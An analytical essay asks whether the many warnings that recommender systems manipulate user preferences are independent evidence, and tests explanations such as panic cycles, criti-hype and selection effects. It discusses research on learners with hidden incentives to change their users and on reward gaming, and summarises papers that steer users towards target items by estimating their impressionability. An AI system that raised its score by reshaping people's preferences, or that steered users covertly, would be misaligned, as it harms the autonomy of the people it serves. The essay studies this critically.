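Eli Pariser ran the activist group MoveOn before he wrote *The Filter Bubble* (2011), which gave the critics their best-known term. The book describes a loop in which a filter uses your clicks to infer what interests you and shows you more of it, and what you read then shapes what you care about and click next. A myopic system could produce this loop without gaining anything from narrowing your interests. Pariser's main argument therefore supports the influence and occurrence claims but doesn't address the incentive claim, although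 he also warned about marketers who record which kinds of appeal work on which person.

Tristan Harris started from design, and in 2013, while working at Google, he circulated a slide deck asking his colleagues to respect users' attention. He later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. His central argument is that companies competing for attention must exploit psychological weaknesses or lose out to companies that do. It mostly concerns what Grace called distorted-looking. When Harris says that the technology changes people, he usually attributes the pressure to change them to the market, and he treats ranking software as one tool alongside notifications and endless scrolling.

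Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, came closest to Russell's wording. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, published in January 2019, she argued that technology companies sell predictions of what people will do. Buyers pay more for more certain predictions, and the surest way to make a prediction come true is to intervene. Russell's book, which claimed that algorithms make users more predictable, came out nine months later. But Zuboff was describing companies that deliberately modify behavior because customers pay them to. One of her examples is the game Pokémon Go, which drew players towards businesses that had paid for the visits. This changed where players went, but perhaps not their tastes.

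François Chollet, an AI engineer at Google, posted his warning on Twitter in March 2018, just after Facebook admitted that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained information on 50 million of its users. National Herald's *Google staffer's Twitter appeal to not help Facebook's scary AI research* reproduces the thread. Chollet wrote that Facebook can both measure people and control what they read. He concluded that it could run an "optimization loop for human behavior", observing its targets and adjusting what they see until they show the desired opinions. He developed the same argument in an essay later that month.

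He did not generally side with people who warn about AI. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (Boaz, 2017) discusses an essay he had recently written against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. So a shared belief in runaway AI can't explain why he agreed with AI safety researchers about feeds.

But Chollet agreed with them only in part. In his loop, somebody first picks the opinions the system should produce, so changing people *is* the objective. The incentive claim is about a system scored on something else, such as clicks, where changing people turns out to raise the score. Chollet also rejected the generality claim. According to Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018), he wrote that "essentially nothing about the threat described applies to Google", nor to Amazon or Apple, and that it hardly applied to Twitter in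 practice. Google owns YouTube, which other authors treat as a leading example of the problem. Chollet had an obvious interest in exempting Google, his employer, and that interest also makes his warning about a rival weaker evidence.

### Ratings that follow the recommendation

Researchers on information systems came to the subject by experiment. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues at the University of Minnesota asked users of the film site MovieLens to rate films they had rated before. They showed some users a predicted rating that they had secretly raised or lowered, and the new ratings moved towards the number on the screen. A decade later, Gediminas Adomavicius, Jingjing Zhang and two colleagues published further experiments under the title *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

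Despite its title, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem from Russell's passage. It defines "preference pollution" as an effect of recommendations on the preferences users state after consuming an item, when recommendations are expected to have no effect. A viewer who has watched a film should be rating the film, regardless of the number shown beforehand. Companies train their systems on these ratings, so the effect makes the training data worse. The paper treats it as an unintended bias that designers should remove because it harms both the recommender and the user.

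A hidden reward for shifting ratings could still be present. Suppose the system predicts four stars for a film that a viewer would have given three, and seeing the prediction raises the viewer's rating to 3.5. The system's measured error falls from 1 to 0.5, though it has learned nothing about the viewer. A designer who selected systems for measured accuracy could end up favoring those whose predictions influence ratings most. Adomavicius and colleagues provide evidence relevant to this argument, but they don't claim that systems learn to exploit the effect. A changed rating also doesn't prove a changed taste, since someone may report 3.5 stars and be no more inclined to watch a similar film.

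### Systems that learn to change their users

AI safety researchers were discussing related problems before Russell's book. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language and treat it as their reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that a powerful machine might satisfy this goal by filling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Their exchange isn't an early statement of the preference-manipulation claim, because the machine fakes the sign of success without changing what anyone wants.

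Stuart Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) is a closer match. It considers an agent that learns its goals from people while already acting on the goals it has. Acquiring some new goals would serve its current goals better than acquiring others, so the agent has a motive to manipulate the learning process, which it could do by influencing the people it learns from. This claim is about the incentives of hypothetical agents, so it doesn't depend on how easily people change or what any deployed system does.

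The first account to cover existing recommender systems in these terms came from Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman in 2018. They work across philosophy and artificial intelligence, and they describe software whose reward depends on what its user does. In state $s_i$, the software picks the action $a$ with the largest expected value,

$$\sum_j P(s_j\mid a,s_i)\,U(a,s_j),$$

where $s_j$ is a possible outcome, such as a click or a refusal, and $U$ is what the software gains from it. Such software benefits by steering the user. But steering here means only picking the item with the best prospects, given how the user already tends to respond. The probabilities $P$ can stay exactly the same, and with them the user's tastes.

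Burr and his co-authors treat changes in the user separately, as "second-order effects", in which a history of recommendations alters the user's beliefs or wants, and so alters $P$. They suggest that this can happen as a side effect even when the software gains only from immediate actions, and that a feedback loop might then produce polarization or addiction, though they found the evidence on addiction inconclusive. They apply the framework widely, to video games, fitness trackers and news feeds, but their claim across all these settings is that the software gains by steering behavior.

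One of the three authors' examples is about software misreading people's preferences, which can happen without changing them. A model trained partly on the clicks of BBC readers ranked tabloids such as the *Daily Mirror* above the BBC itself. The authors suggest that such software learns what people can't resist, which may not be what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point with their example of a bowl of chips.

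A year later, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues put the incentive claim in machine learning terms in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. They noted that the choice of content can change users' preferences or drive users away, and argued that certain training methods could give a system a hidden incentive to cause such changes. Bova (2019), announcing a reading group on the paper in Cambridge that May, gave the example of a machine that predicts when someone wants coffee. The machine learns that the person drinks coffee in the morning, so it wakes them when they try to sleep in.

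*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a fuller version of earlier work, may contain the most exact early wording of the claim. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike note that a system trained on people's feedback can do better by changing what people want, "making them easier to satisfy". They distinguish two ways to gain. A system can change $P(x)$, the mix of user types $x$ on the service, or $P(y\mid x)$, the clicks $y$ made by a given type of user. Driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict changes $P(x)$ and improves the score without changing what anyone wants. Only a change in $P(y\mid x)$ could involve a preference shift, and even then the change might be in what users know.

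Krueger and colleagues are careful about the occurrence claim, saying they don't hold such incentives responsible for most, let alone all, of the trouble with filter bubbles and fake news. They also distinguish between incentives that are present, incentives that a learner would respond to, and incentives that it actually pursues. Russell's much stronger version of the claim appeared in *Human Compatible* in October 2019.

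| Who and when | What changes | Who or what gains | Parts asserted | Links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galbraith, 1958 | Wants for goods | The seller | All four, about firms | Hayek disputes him |
| Pariser, 2011 | Interests and outlook | Nobody need gain | Influence, occurrence | Three later groups cite him |
| Harris, from 2013 | Mainly attention | The company | Influence, occurrence | His group's figures and words appear in later work |
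| Adomavicius and colleagues, 2013 and 2022 | Reported ratings | Nobody; the data get worse | Influence, on ratings only | Cite Cosley and Pariser |
| Armstrong, 2015 | The source of an agent's goals | The agent | Incentive | Krueger and Leike cite other work of his |
| Lanier, 2018 | Behavior | The platform and its customers | Influence, occurrence; a business incentive | Appears with Harris and Zuboff in *The Social Dilemma* |
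| Chollet, 2018 | Opinions | Whoever picks the target | Influence, and partly occurrence; denies generality | Responds to the Facebook scandal |
| Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018 | Behavior, with wants as a side effect | The software | Incentive to steer behavior; influence tentatively | Cite Pariser and Russell's group |
| Zuboff, 2019 | Behavior | The company | Influence, occurrence; a business incentive | Appears with Harris and Lanier in the film |
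| Krueger and colleagues, 2019 and 2020 | The mix of users, and their interests | The learner | Incentive | Cite Pariser, Armstrong and Russell's group |
| Russell, 2019 | Preferences | The learner | All four | Co-author of Carroll's paper |

### The same words for different claims

Most of these authors could accept the sentence "recommender systems manipulate their users", but they would disagree about which remedy would stop it. If a platform let human editors order its feed and stopped training the ranking on users' responses, that would remove the learner Krueger and colleagues worry about, but a company that sells predictions of its users' behavior would still profit from steering them. If the platform sold subscriptions instead of predictions, the incentive Zuboff describes would disappear, but a learner scored on clicks could still gain by changing users' tastes. Hiding the predicted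 star ratings would remove the bias that Adomavicius and colleagues describe but leave the other two problems in place.

It is therefore a mistake to count these authors as witnesses to one fact. Evidence that a company intends to modify behavior doesn't show that its software learns to change preferences to get more clicks, and ratings could be biased even if neither were true. The groups do share a weaker claim, that what a system shows people can affect what they later say or do. Hayek accepted a claim at least as strong about culture in general.

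The vocabulary makes the differences easy to miss. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) state that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This is harmless in a model where one number stands for all four, but a reader adding up support could easily count a finding about opinions as a second finding about preferences.

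### Who had read whom

The writers who agree most closely also had the most contact. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022), a set of slides, includes one headed "Genesis of Paper" that quotes Russell's sentence about the algorithm learning to modify the user's mind. Their agreement with Russell about the incentive is therefore not independent. But the slides also cite psychology research on the influence claim. In one experiment, researchers secretly altered people's recorded answers about their preferences, and many of the people then changed their views to match the false record. That result doesn't depend on Russell's work, though it concerns survey answers rather than months of using a feed.

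Russell co-authored Carroll's paper, so it isn't a separate source either. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit the worry to Russell and then build on Krueger's work, which they present as connecting "this problem" to a formal concept. Their account suggests that Krueger's group was following Russell, but the dates are evidence against that. The group's workshop paper was circulating in May 2019, five months before *Human Compatible*, and the 2020 version doesn't cite the book.

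This gives some reason to count Krueger and Russell separately, though a publication date shows only that someone had the idea by then, and Russell may have been presenting his before he published it. The two also worked in the same research community. Krueger and colleagues cite a paper on reward design that Russell wrote with Dragan and others, and they thank the AI safety teams at DeepMind and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked. Jan Leike, one of Krueger's co-authors, also wrote with Armstrong. Kasirzadeh and Evans thank Micah Carroll, as well as Tom Everitt and Sebastian Farquhar, who had studied related incentives. Researchers who read each other's drafts catch many errors, but they are also likely to miss the same ones.

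Burr and his co-authors worked outside this circle and published before Russell's book. But they adapted their definition of a learning agent from the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, and they discussed his group's papers on aligning machines with human values. They also drew on critics of social media. They cited Pariser, and they reported that people spent 59 minutes a day on Facebook and that 64 percent of users regretted it, figures that came partly from Time Well Spent, an organization Harris had started. By 2018, at least one academic paper had combined Russell's approach to AI with the critics' account of social media.

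In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon made the same connection in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, written for a much larger audience on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many AI safety researchers read. They open with a quotation from Harris's Center for Humane Technology, then argue that improving recommender systems would help researchers learn to make far more capable AI act on human values. Their main complaint is about misreading people, because clicks and viewing time are poor measures of what users care about, although they also warn of addiction and political radicalization as side effects. Later posts on the forum and its sister site that link to theirs include a review of Zuboff's book and a call for collaborators that followed a podcast interview with Harris.

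The discussion under the post also includes disagreement, which a list of warnings would omit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, examined the links offered as evidence of harm and wrote that he was "pretty unconvinced that there even is a major problem", though he wasn't convinced that there was no problem either. Vendrov came to agree that the evidence was weak, and in October 2021 the authors added a note to the post saying so. An engineer on Netflix's recommender questioned the whole framing. He argued that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so its interests should match those of its customers, at least if people spend their money on what they want. His argument is about the company's incentive and doesn't settle what its software is scored on, but he builds such a system and read the case for concern without accepting it.

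Russell had some contact with the critics' ideas. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite his 2019 talk *Filter Bubbles and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and "filter bubble" is Pariser's phrase. He may well have taken his picture of what social media had done to people from the critics, but the explanation based on a reward-maximizing agent came from his own field.

### How many origins remain

The incentive claim, that a learner can raise its score by changing its users, probably has one or two separate origins. The versions from Ashton and Franklin, Carroll's group, and Kasirzadeh and Evans trace back to Russell or Krueger. Armstrong, Krueger and Russell shared colleagues and a theory. Burr and his co-authors are the best candidates for a second origin, but they described an incentive to change users' behavior and treated changes in what users want as a side effect. The count could be two if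 only personal contact spoils independence, but it is closer to one if a common theory counts as a common source, as it did for the two chemists who both believed in phlogiston. This choice matters because two independent groups are much stronger evidence than one. Still, the claim follows from a model, so anyone can check the derivation, and a sound derivation would be just as good if only one person had found it.

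The influence claim has more support, with perhaps three separate origins, if it means only that what people see affects what they say they like. Galbraith and the economists reached it by thinking about advertising, Cosley's successors by changing the numbers on a screen, and psychologists by altering people's recorded answers. The experiments provide most of the evidence because their results could have contradicted the claim. None of these sources shows that a feed can change lasting wants enough, and predictably enough, for a system to profit from it. The critics and Russell offer arguments and examples for that stronger claim, and the more cautious authors leave it open.

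Agreement on the occurrence claim is the most misleading. Pariser, Harris, Lanier, Zuboff, Chollet and Russell all say or imply that platforms are already changing people, but they were looking at the same few companies, and Harris, Lanier and Zuboff even appeared in the same film. Pariser may count separately because he wrote years before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which would make two independent origins at most. Even two is generous, because Pariser's loop doesn't require that a higher score be the *reason* for the change. Russell is nearly alone in claiming that it is. Krueger's group and Carroll's, who had studied the incentive most closely, declined to say that it explained what platforms had done.

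Russell is the only clear origin of the generality claim. Galbraith generalized about sellers, and Burr and his co-authors generalized about steering behavior. Chollet, the only other person in the table who directly addressed whether the danger extended beyond a single company, said it mostly didn't.

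## Shared analogies, shared politics and the selection of who looks

Two people who have never met can make the same mistake if they start with the same expectations. Checking whether they had read each other's work won't reveal those shared expectations. People might agree that recommender systems manipulate preferences because they all know a story about hidden persuaders, because they distrust large technology companies, or because only worried people take up the subject. Each explanation could produce the agreement we see even if the claim were false, so it helps to look for evidence that one of these explanations would lead us to expect and the claim's truth alone would not.

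### The popcorn experiment

In September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary held a press conference about an experiment at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. He said that for six weeks he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen every five seconds during a film, too briefly for anyone to read, and that popcorn sales had risen by 58 percent and cola sales by 18 percent. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* recounts that many people already feared advertisers could control consumers like puppets, and that the news caused an uproar. The editor of the *Saturday Review* denounced the technique, the CIA reported on its possible uses, and Britain, Australia and the American broadcasters' association banned it without testing it.

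Nobody had shown that the technique worked. The psychologist John Vokey notes in *Subliminal Messages* that Vicary never published the study, and accounts still disagree about its year and whether each flash lasted three milliseconds or a third of one. An independent company tested his machine and found no increase in sales. In 1962, Vicary admitted that he had done no research beyond what he needed to file a patent. Canada's public broadcaster had run its own test in 1958, flashing "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday program, but nobody called. When the broadcaster asked viewers to guess the message, about 500 wrote in, and almost half of them said the show had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about Vicary's popcorn claim.

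The magazine editor, the intelligence agency and the bodies behind the bans all relied on one press conference by Vicary, who was selling the technique. Before his admission, an observer could have counted them as separate groups that took the danger seriously. Many people still believed in the technique long after he made it. By the 1980s, according to Vokey, more than 80 percent of Americans had heard of subliminal advertising, and roughly 70 percent of those thought it increased sales. If people had believed in it because of Vicary's data, his admission should have weakened that belief more. The familiar picture of a hidden persuader better explains why the belief lasted.

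The fear that flashed messages could control cinema audiences was exaggerated, though the flashes may have some effect. A Scientific American article describes an experiment that its author helped to run, in which more than 80 percent of thirsty volunteers chose a brand of iced tea over mineral water after seeing its name flashed for 23 milliseconds, compared with 30 percent of thirsty volunteers who had not seen it. Later work by the same group found that the flashes influenced only thirsty people who liked the brand but didn't drink it regularly. Recommender systems' influence on users could likewise be real but too small or too dependent on circumstances for a system to gain much from it.

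### Radio, comics and television

Popular alarm about media has a long history. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared them to alcoholics. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Researchers later asked almost identical questions about comic books, television, video games and social media.

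Orben describes a cycle with four stages. The public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians gain by sharing the worry but leave scientists to find the answer. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they can finish, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it. If people raise an alarm about every popular new medium, then their alarm about social media has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence that social media is harmful.

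But Orben's history shows how often people become alarmed about new technology, without showing that their fears were false. In her account, evidence never settled those fears, and people moved on to the next device. We no longer worry about radio dramas, for example, but nobody established that Preston's patients were fine.

Familiarity also seems to calm people. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that personal experience with a new technology reduces the belief that it corrupts the young, and observes that hardly anyone now complains about writing, as Socrates did. Worry about feeds may likewise fade as more people grow up with them, but that would not be good evidence against critics who say feeds manipulate preferences, because we would expect it whether feeds had left people alone or changed them thoroughly. A person whose tastes a feed has changed will probably like the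 feed, and may well approve of the change.

The content of a warning is more informative than its timing. Radio in Preston's day sent the same program to every listener and could not learn from any of them, so she worried about what the programs contained and how much children listened. A recurring panic should produce more complaints of this kind, about addicted children and harmful content, and social media has attracted plenty of them. Such a panic is much less likely to produce a claim about training objectives and time horizons, which applies to some feed designs but not others. Krueger's warning would no longer apply if the platform removed the learning algorithm, whereas a general fear of new media would persist.

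*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies the idea of panic cycles to AI ethics, and adds that even genuine concerns are often old ones. Using a faked video for blackmail, for example, is an old crime committed with a new tool. Much of the popular case about feeds is also old, since Galbraith made most of it about advertising in 1958. But he didn't have software that learns on its own which changes in people improve its score. So if a shared picture is responsible for the agreement, it should explain agreement on the older parts of the case better than agreement on the part about this software, which Galbraith couldn't have written.

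### Other people's minds

Critics of a medium seldom report that it has ruined them. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the "third-person effect", the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. Orben quotes an observation that the critics, journalists and researchers in a panic are often "interestingly immune" to the harm they describe. A commenter in one online discussion of recommender systems wrote that social media had made friends and family more toxic, then wondered whether they had always been like that.

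If this tendency drives the agreement, we would expect people to sincerely report strong effects on others even where there are none. Because nearly everyone has the tendency, every group could do this without reading the others' work, which makes it a more worrying common cause than a shared book.

However, the third-person effect doesn't show which estimate is mistaken. Suppose everyone on a platform rates its influence on themselves at 2 out of 10 and its influence on the average user at 6. The two ratings can't both be right, because the average user is the average of these same people. But the true figure could be 6, in which case they are right about others and have failed to notice how much the platform influenced them.

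People can also overestimate how much something has influenced them. Both accounts of the Vicary affair draw on a 1991 study of self-help cassettes by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues. The researchers gave 237 people tapes that supposedly contained hidden messages to improve either memory or self-confidence, but secretly swapped half the labels. After five weeks the tapes had improved neither, yet people believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. A user's report that a feed changed them, or didn't, is therefore weak evidence.

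Experiments that measure the participants themselves avoid the third-person effect. Cosley's group, for example, recorded how MovieLens users' ratings changed, so it didn't have to ask them whether anything had influenced them. A derivation of the incentive claim also avoids the effect, because it openly assumes some degree of influence and a reader can dispute that assumption. The effect mostly weakens the essays, films and interviews, which rely on the writer's impression of how other people have been affected.

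### When an analogy is only a starting point

A misleading analogy can still lead someone to a good argument. Malthus's essay helped Darwin and Wallace arrive at natural selection, but people can accept the theory without accepting his views about people, because the evidence for it comes from elsewhere. The origin of an idea matters less once someone has argued for it on other grounds. One can test how much an argument depends on an analogy by removing the analogy and checking whether the remaining reasons still support the conclusion.

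Krueger's argument holds up well against this. It requires a learner, a score, and users who respond differently after some recommendations, but not a persuader who wants anything. The puppet master analogy fits it badly because a puppet master knows which way he wants the puppet to move. The analogy fits Chollet's and Zuboff's versions much better because someone in them chooses the behavior the system should produce. It therefore best explains the warnings that differ most from the incentive claim.

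AI safety researchers, though, often imagine a machine that satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its makers would hate, like the smiley-face machine in Yudkowsky's objection. Someone with this picture in mind who sees a feed scored on clicks will soon ask whether it could raise its score by changing the user. This may explain why Armstrong, Krueger and Russell all arrived at similar claims. Even so, people who don't share their expectations can check whether the derivation works. The occurrence claim has weaker support, because without the picture it rests on field evidence that its supporters often didn't cite.

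### Distrust of technology companies

Many people who warn about manipulation dislike the power of large technology companies and highly value personal autonomy. The political explanation is that these attitudes would have led them to the same conclusion whatever the feeds were doing. Such accusations are easy to make. Gregory Lewis gives examples in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* and a companion essay, including a conservative who tells an opponent that he is only repeating the liberal party line. That accusation needs support beyond the fact that the opponent is a liberal.

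The quarrel between Galbraith and Hayek is a useful early test because they took opposite sides on the main political question. Hayek rejected Galbraith's conclusions about economic growth but agreed that people learn most of their wants from others. Their politics seems to have affected how much they objected to this influence more than whether they believed it existed. Similarly, two people could agree that a feed gave a user a new taste, but only the one who values autonomy more might call it manipulation.

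Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's boasts about its technology at face value and presents them as dangers. Vice extended the idea to warnings that AI will kill everyone. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it to a complaint by the writer and activist Cory Doctorow about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors. Zuckerberg has every reason to say that Meta's technology is very good at making people buy things, because the company's shares would be worth a great deal if that were true.

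Doctorow had set out his case in a short book, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). On his blog Pluralistic (2020), he wrote that the mind-control thesis gives the companies "far too much credit". He didn't believe that they had built a mind-control ray to sell fidget spinners and that Cambridge Analytica had then hijacked it to turn people into racists. Taylor Owen, who interviewed him, said in the Machines Like Us podcast transcript that Zuboff and Harris were convinced the companies had a weapon that could change how people think. Doctorow replied, according to the summary on Big Tech, that showing cheerleaders advertisements for cheerleading uniforms isn't mind control, because the company has only found people who already wanted a uniform.

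He thinks the real problem is monopoly. If the dominant search engine gives a wrong answer, people will believe it because they look nowhere else. In a summary published by Boing Boing (2020), he also suggests that the stronger story appeals to people because powerful companies do collude with regulators, and people who have seen real conspiracies find further ones easier to believe.

Vicary's case fits this charge. He exaggerated what the product he was selling could do, and his critics spread the exaggeration more effectively than he could have. Similarly, when critics of a platform quote its promises to advertisers, their agreement with the company adds no independent evidence, and those promises were weak evidence to begin with.

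However, criti-hype explains some versions of the claim better than others. Platforms boast that advertisers can reach and persuade people. They don't boast that their ranking software has learned to alter users' tastes because users with altered tastes click more. That boast would alarm users without attracting any advertisers. A critic who repeats the company's boasts will therefore make a claim like Zuboff's or Chollet's, and is unlikely to arrive at Krueger's.

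Doctorow is also evidence against the political explanation. He distrusts these companies at least as much as Harris does and wants governments to break up their power, yet he rejects the claim that they control minds. So distrust of big technology companies doesn't inevitably lead people to believe that claim. His rejection also counts against the influence claim itself, although he has a motive for it, since his rival theory, monopoly, explains more if persuasion explains less. The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that both problems are real, which is quite possible. A monopoly on what people see would make even weak influence matter more, because there would be fewer of Hayek's competing influences.

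Critics of AI doom who accept the manipulation claim would be better witnesses, since they have no wish to support AI safety researchers. Chollet is one, though he exempted his employer. Very few other examples have turned up, and Vinsel's followers tend to doubt both doom and manipulation.

### Engineers who steer users on purpose

Some engineers regard changing users' interests as a feature, so they can't be accused of inventing the idea to embarrass the industry. In *Influential Recommender System*, Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022) complain that ordinary recommender systems are passive because they only follow the interests a user already has. A business may want customers to like a new or promoted product that doesn't appeal to them yet. Zhu and colleagues propose a system that leads the user to such a product through a series of recommendations, which they call an influence path.

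Their example is Eric, who has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix*. The system's goal is to get him to watch *The Notebook*, a romance. It first recommends *The Abyss*, then *The Terminator* and *Avatar*, all science fiction films by James Cameron. *Avatar* also has a love story, so the system next recommends Cameron's *Titanic*, after which *The Notebook* no longer seems an odd suggestion. The system also estimates each user's "impressionability" and takes larger steps with people who seem easier to influence.

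Zhu and colleagues tested the method on records from 6,040 users of MovieLens and 896 users of the music site Last.fm, choosing the targets at random. Within 20 recommendations, the path reached its target for 25.9 percent of the MovieLens users and 14.2 percent of the Last.fm users. The best competing methods managed 7.3 and 6.3 percent. To measure the change in interest, they compared the probability that a user would accept the target $i_t$ after the history $s_h$ alone with the probability after the history and the path $s_p$ together:

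$$\log P(i_t\mid s_h\oplus s_p)-\log P(i_t\mid s_h).$$

The average increase on MovieLens was 2.61. If the logarithms are natural, a typical user became about 14 times as likely to accept the target.

No user took part, so these results support the influence claim less strongly than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues assume that people accept every recommendation, so "reaching the target" means only that the system eventually recommended it, not that anybody liked it. The probabilities come from another program they trained to predict the next item in a user's history. On MovieLens, this program's top 20 predictions included the film a person watched next for only 26 percent of users, and on Last.fm the figure was about 5 percent.

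The program's estimates could also rise without any change in taste. People who have watched *Titanic* are more likely than others to enjoy romances, mostly because people who enjoy romances choose to watch it. Adding *Titanic* to Eric's record makes him look like one of them, but if he watched it only because a system put it in front of him, his taste may not have changed. The experiment can't distinguish between a path that changes Eric's taste and one that changes only what the program predicts about him.

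Pan, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation in Social Networks*, are more doubtful about steering people directly, because a user may ignore the item or watch it and gain no new interest. They propose showing the item to the user's friends instead, in the hope that the friends' interest will spread. Their method estimates how likely the user is to interact with the item depending on which friends see it, then chooses the friends by weighing that likelihood against how much they will dislike having the item in their feeds. The calculation accounts for the friends' annoyance, but not for whether the user would want the new interest.

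This method hasn't been tested on live users either. Pan and colleagues used partly simulated data built from three real datasets. Even a successful live test wouldn't show whether preferences had shifted. A user who watches a film after a friend praises it may only have learned that it exists and is good, as in Freitas-Groff's example of the unfamiliar YouTube channel.

Interest in the approach has continued. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, update their estimate of the user after each response and want a method that existing commercial systems could adopt. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) uses a language model to plan the path. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses steering to get neglected items a fairer share of attention.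 It lists "effective advertisement placement" among the benefits of guiding preferences, and notes that most earlier work doesn't make clear how to choose the targets.

These engineers are good evidence against the rival explanation that only enemies of the technology companies think recommendations can redirect people's interests. They publish methods for doing it and recommend them to businesses. But they have their own reason to overrate influence, because a paper about steering looks better if steering works, so Doctorow could fairly say that they are making the same boast as the platforms.

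The researchers who propose steering are not entirely independent of the critics either. Bi's and Pan's groups both present steering as a solution to filter bubbles and opinion polarization, so they accept much of Pariser's account of the problem but propose more influence as the answer. Zhu and colleagues' stated reasons are commercial, which makes their work better evidence of independent recognition.

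More importantly, the engineers make a different claim from Krueger's. In their work, as in Chollet's loop, a person chooses the target and the software works out how to get the user there. That doesn't show that a system scored on clicks would learn to change people without being given that goal. If anything, their descriptions of ordinary recommender systems suggest the opposite. Zhu and colleagues think such systems follow users' interests, and Bi and colleagues think they reinforce them. Neither group describes existing systems as leading people to new tastes in order to collect more clicks, though both had reason to make those systems sound passive, because that makes their own look new.

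### Who goes into the field

Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who told Vendrov and Nixon that their evidence hadn't convinced him, later reviewed the widely read arguments for worrying about recommender systems. He found them poor, though he allowed that less popular ones might be better. He agreed with Vendrov and Nixon's post that the systems operate on a huge scale, but he didn't trust its sources on the harm. He also saw no reason to expect easy fixes, since many of the supposed problems were older than recommender systems. And he doubted that work on recommender systems would do much for the safety of more capable AI, since anyone with that aim could work on it directly.

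Lewis gives a general reason for the last of these doubts. His character Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When he hears that his friend cares more about human welfare, he claims that the opera is best for that too. What is best for one purpose is seldom best for another, so we may suspect that Oliver just likes opera. A project that both repairs social media and prepares the world for advanced AI deserves some of the same suspicion, though Vendrov and Nixon could answer that they only need it to be good for both.

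Shah was harsher about Harris's interview with 80,000 Hours. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp has also had terrible effects without a recommender system, which suggests that recommender systems may not be the cause. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and mentioned lynchings, as if this supported his case. He had replaced his claim about recommender systems with a general complaint about technology companies, as one would expect in a panic. Harris also treated changes at the companies as proof that the critics had been right. Shah replied that companies may change because people shout at them, whether or not the problem is real. Shah did credit Harris with addressing one question, though the answer didn't persuade him. Asked why some other countries had not become more polarized, Harris said that the feedback loop takes hold only where polarization is already high.

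Shah declined to defer to the specialists, even though they might have better reasons for concern than the weak popular arguments. As far as he could tell, they had all become interested because of the same bad arguments, so it wasn't surprising that they still saw a problem. He would consider any argument they gave, but he didn't count their opinion as evidence in itself. When a commenter objected that companies were spending billions on systems trained to keep people on their platforms, he answered that this was a good reason to investigate but not to be confident.

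A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 100 people study recommender systems, 80 because the popular case worried them and 20 for other reasons, such as an interest in statistics. If the claim is true, 95 percent of the first group stay worried after studying the systems, and half of the second group become worried. If the claim is false, 80 percent of the first group stay worried, because people rarely abandon the idea that brought them to a subject, and 10 percent of the second group become worried.

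| How they came to the subject | Worried after study if the claim is true | Worried after study if it is false | Likelihood ratio of one person's worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already worried (80 people) | 76 | 64 | 1.2 |
| For other reasons (20 people) | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| All 100 | 86 | 66 | 1.3 |

A large majority of specialists will be worried whether or not the claim is true, so hearing that "most experts are concerned" should hardly change anyone's mind. A randomly chosen specialist's opinion has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The ratio is 5 for a specialist who came for other reasons and then became worried, which is stronger evidence than nine specialists who arrived worried and stayed worried, even if all nine judged independently. A specialist who arrived worried and then stopped worrying is evidence against the claim, because that change of mind is four times as likely if the claim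 is false.

This kind of selection also happens outside the study of recommender systems. Most people who study a disease think it matters, and we still trust them about it because they have tests that would have revealed their errors. In the example, better evidence would reduce the share of people who stay worried about a false claim from 80 percent to something much lower, and the specialists' agreement would then mean more. Shah's suspicion is reasonable where that evidence is scarce, but it would weaken as experiments accumulated. Selection also affects the skeptics, since people who find the popular case silly seldom study the subject long enough to learn whether a better one exists.

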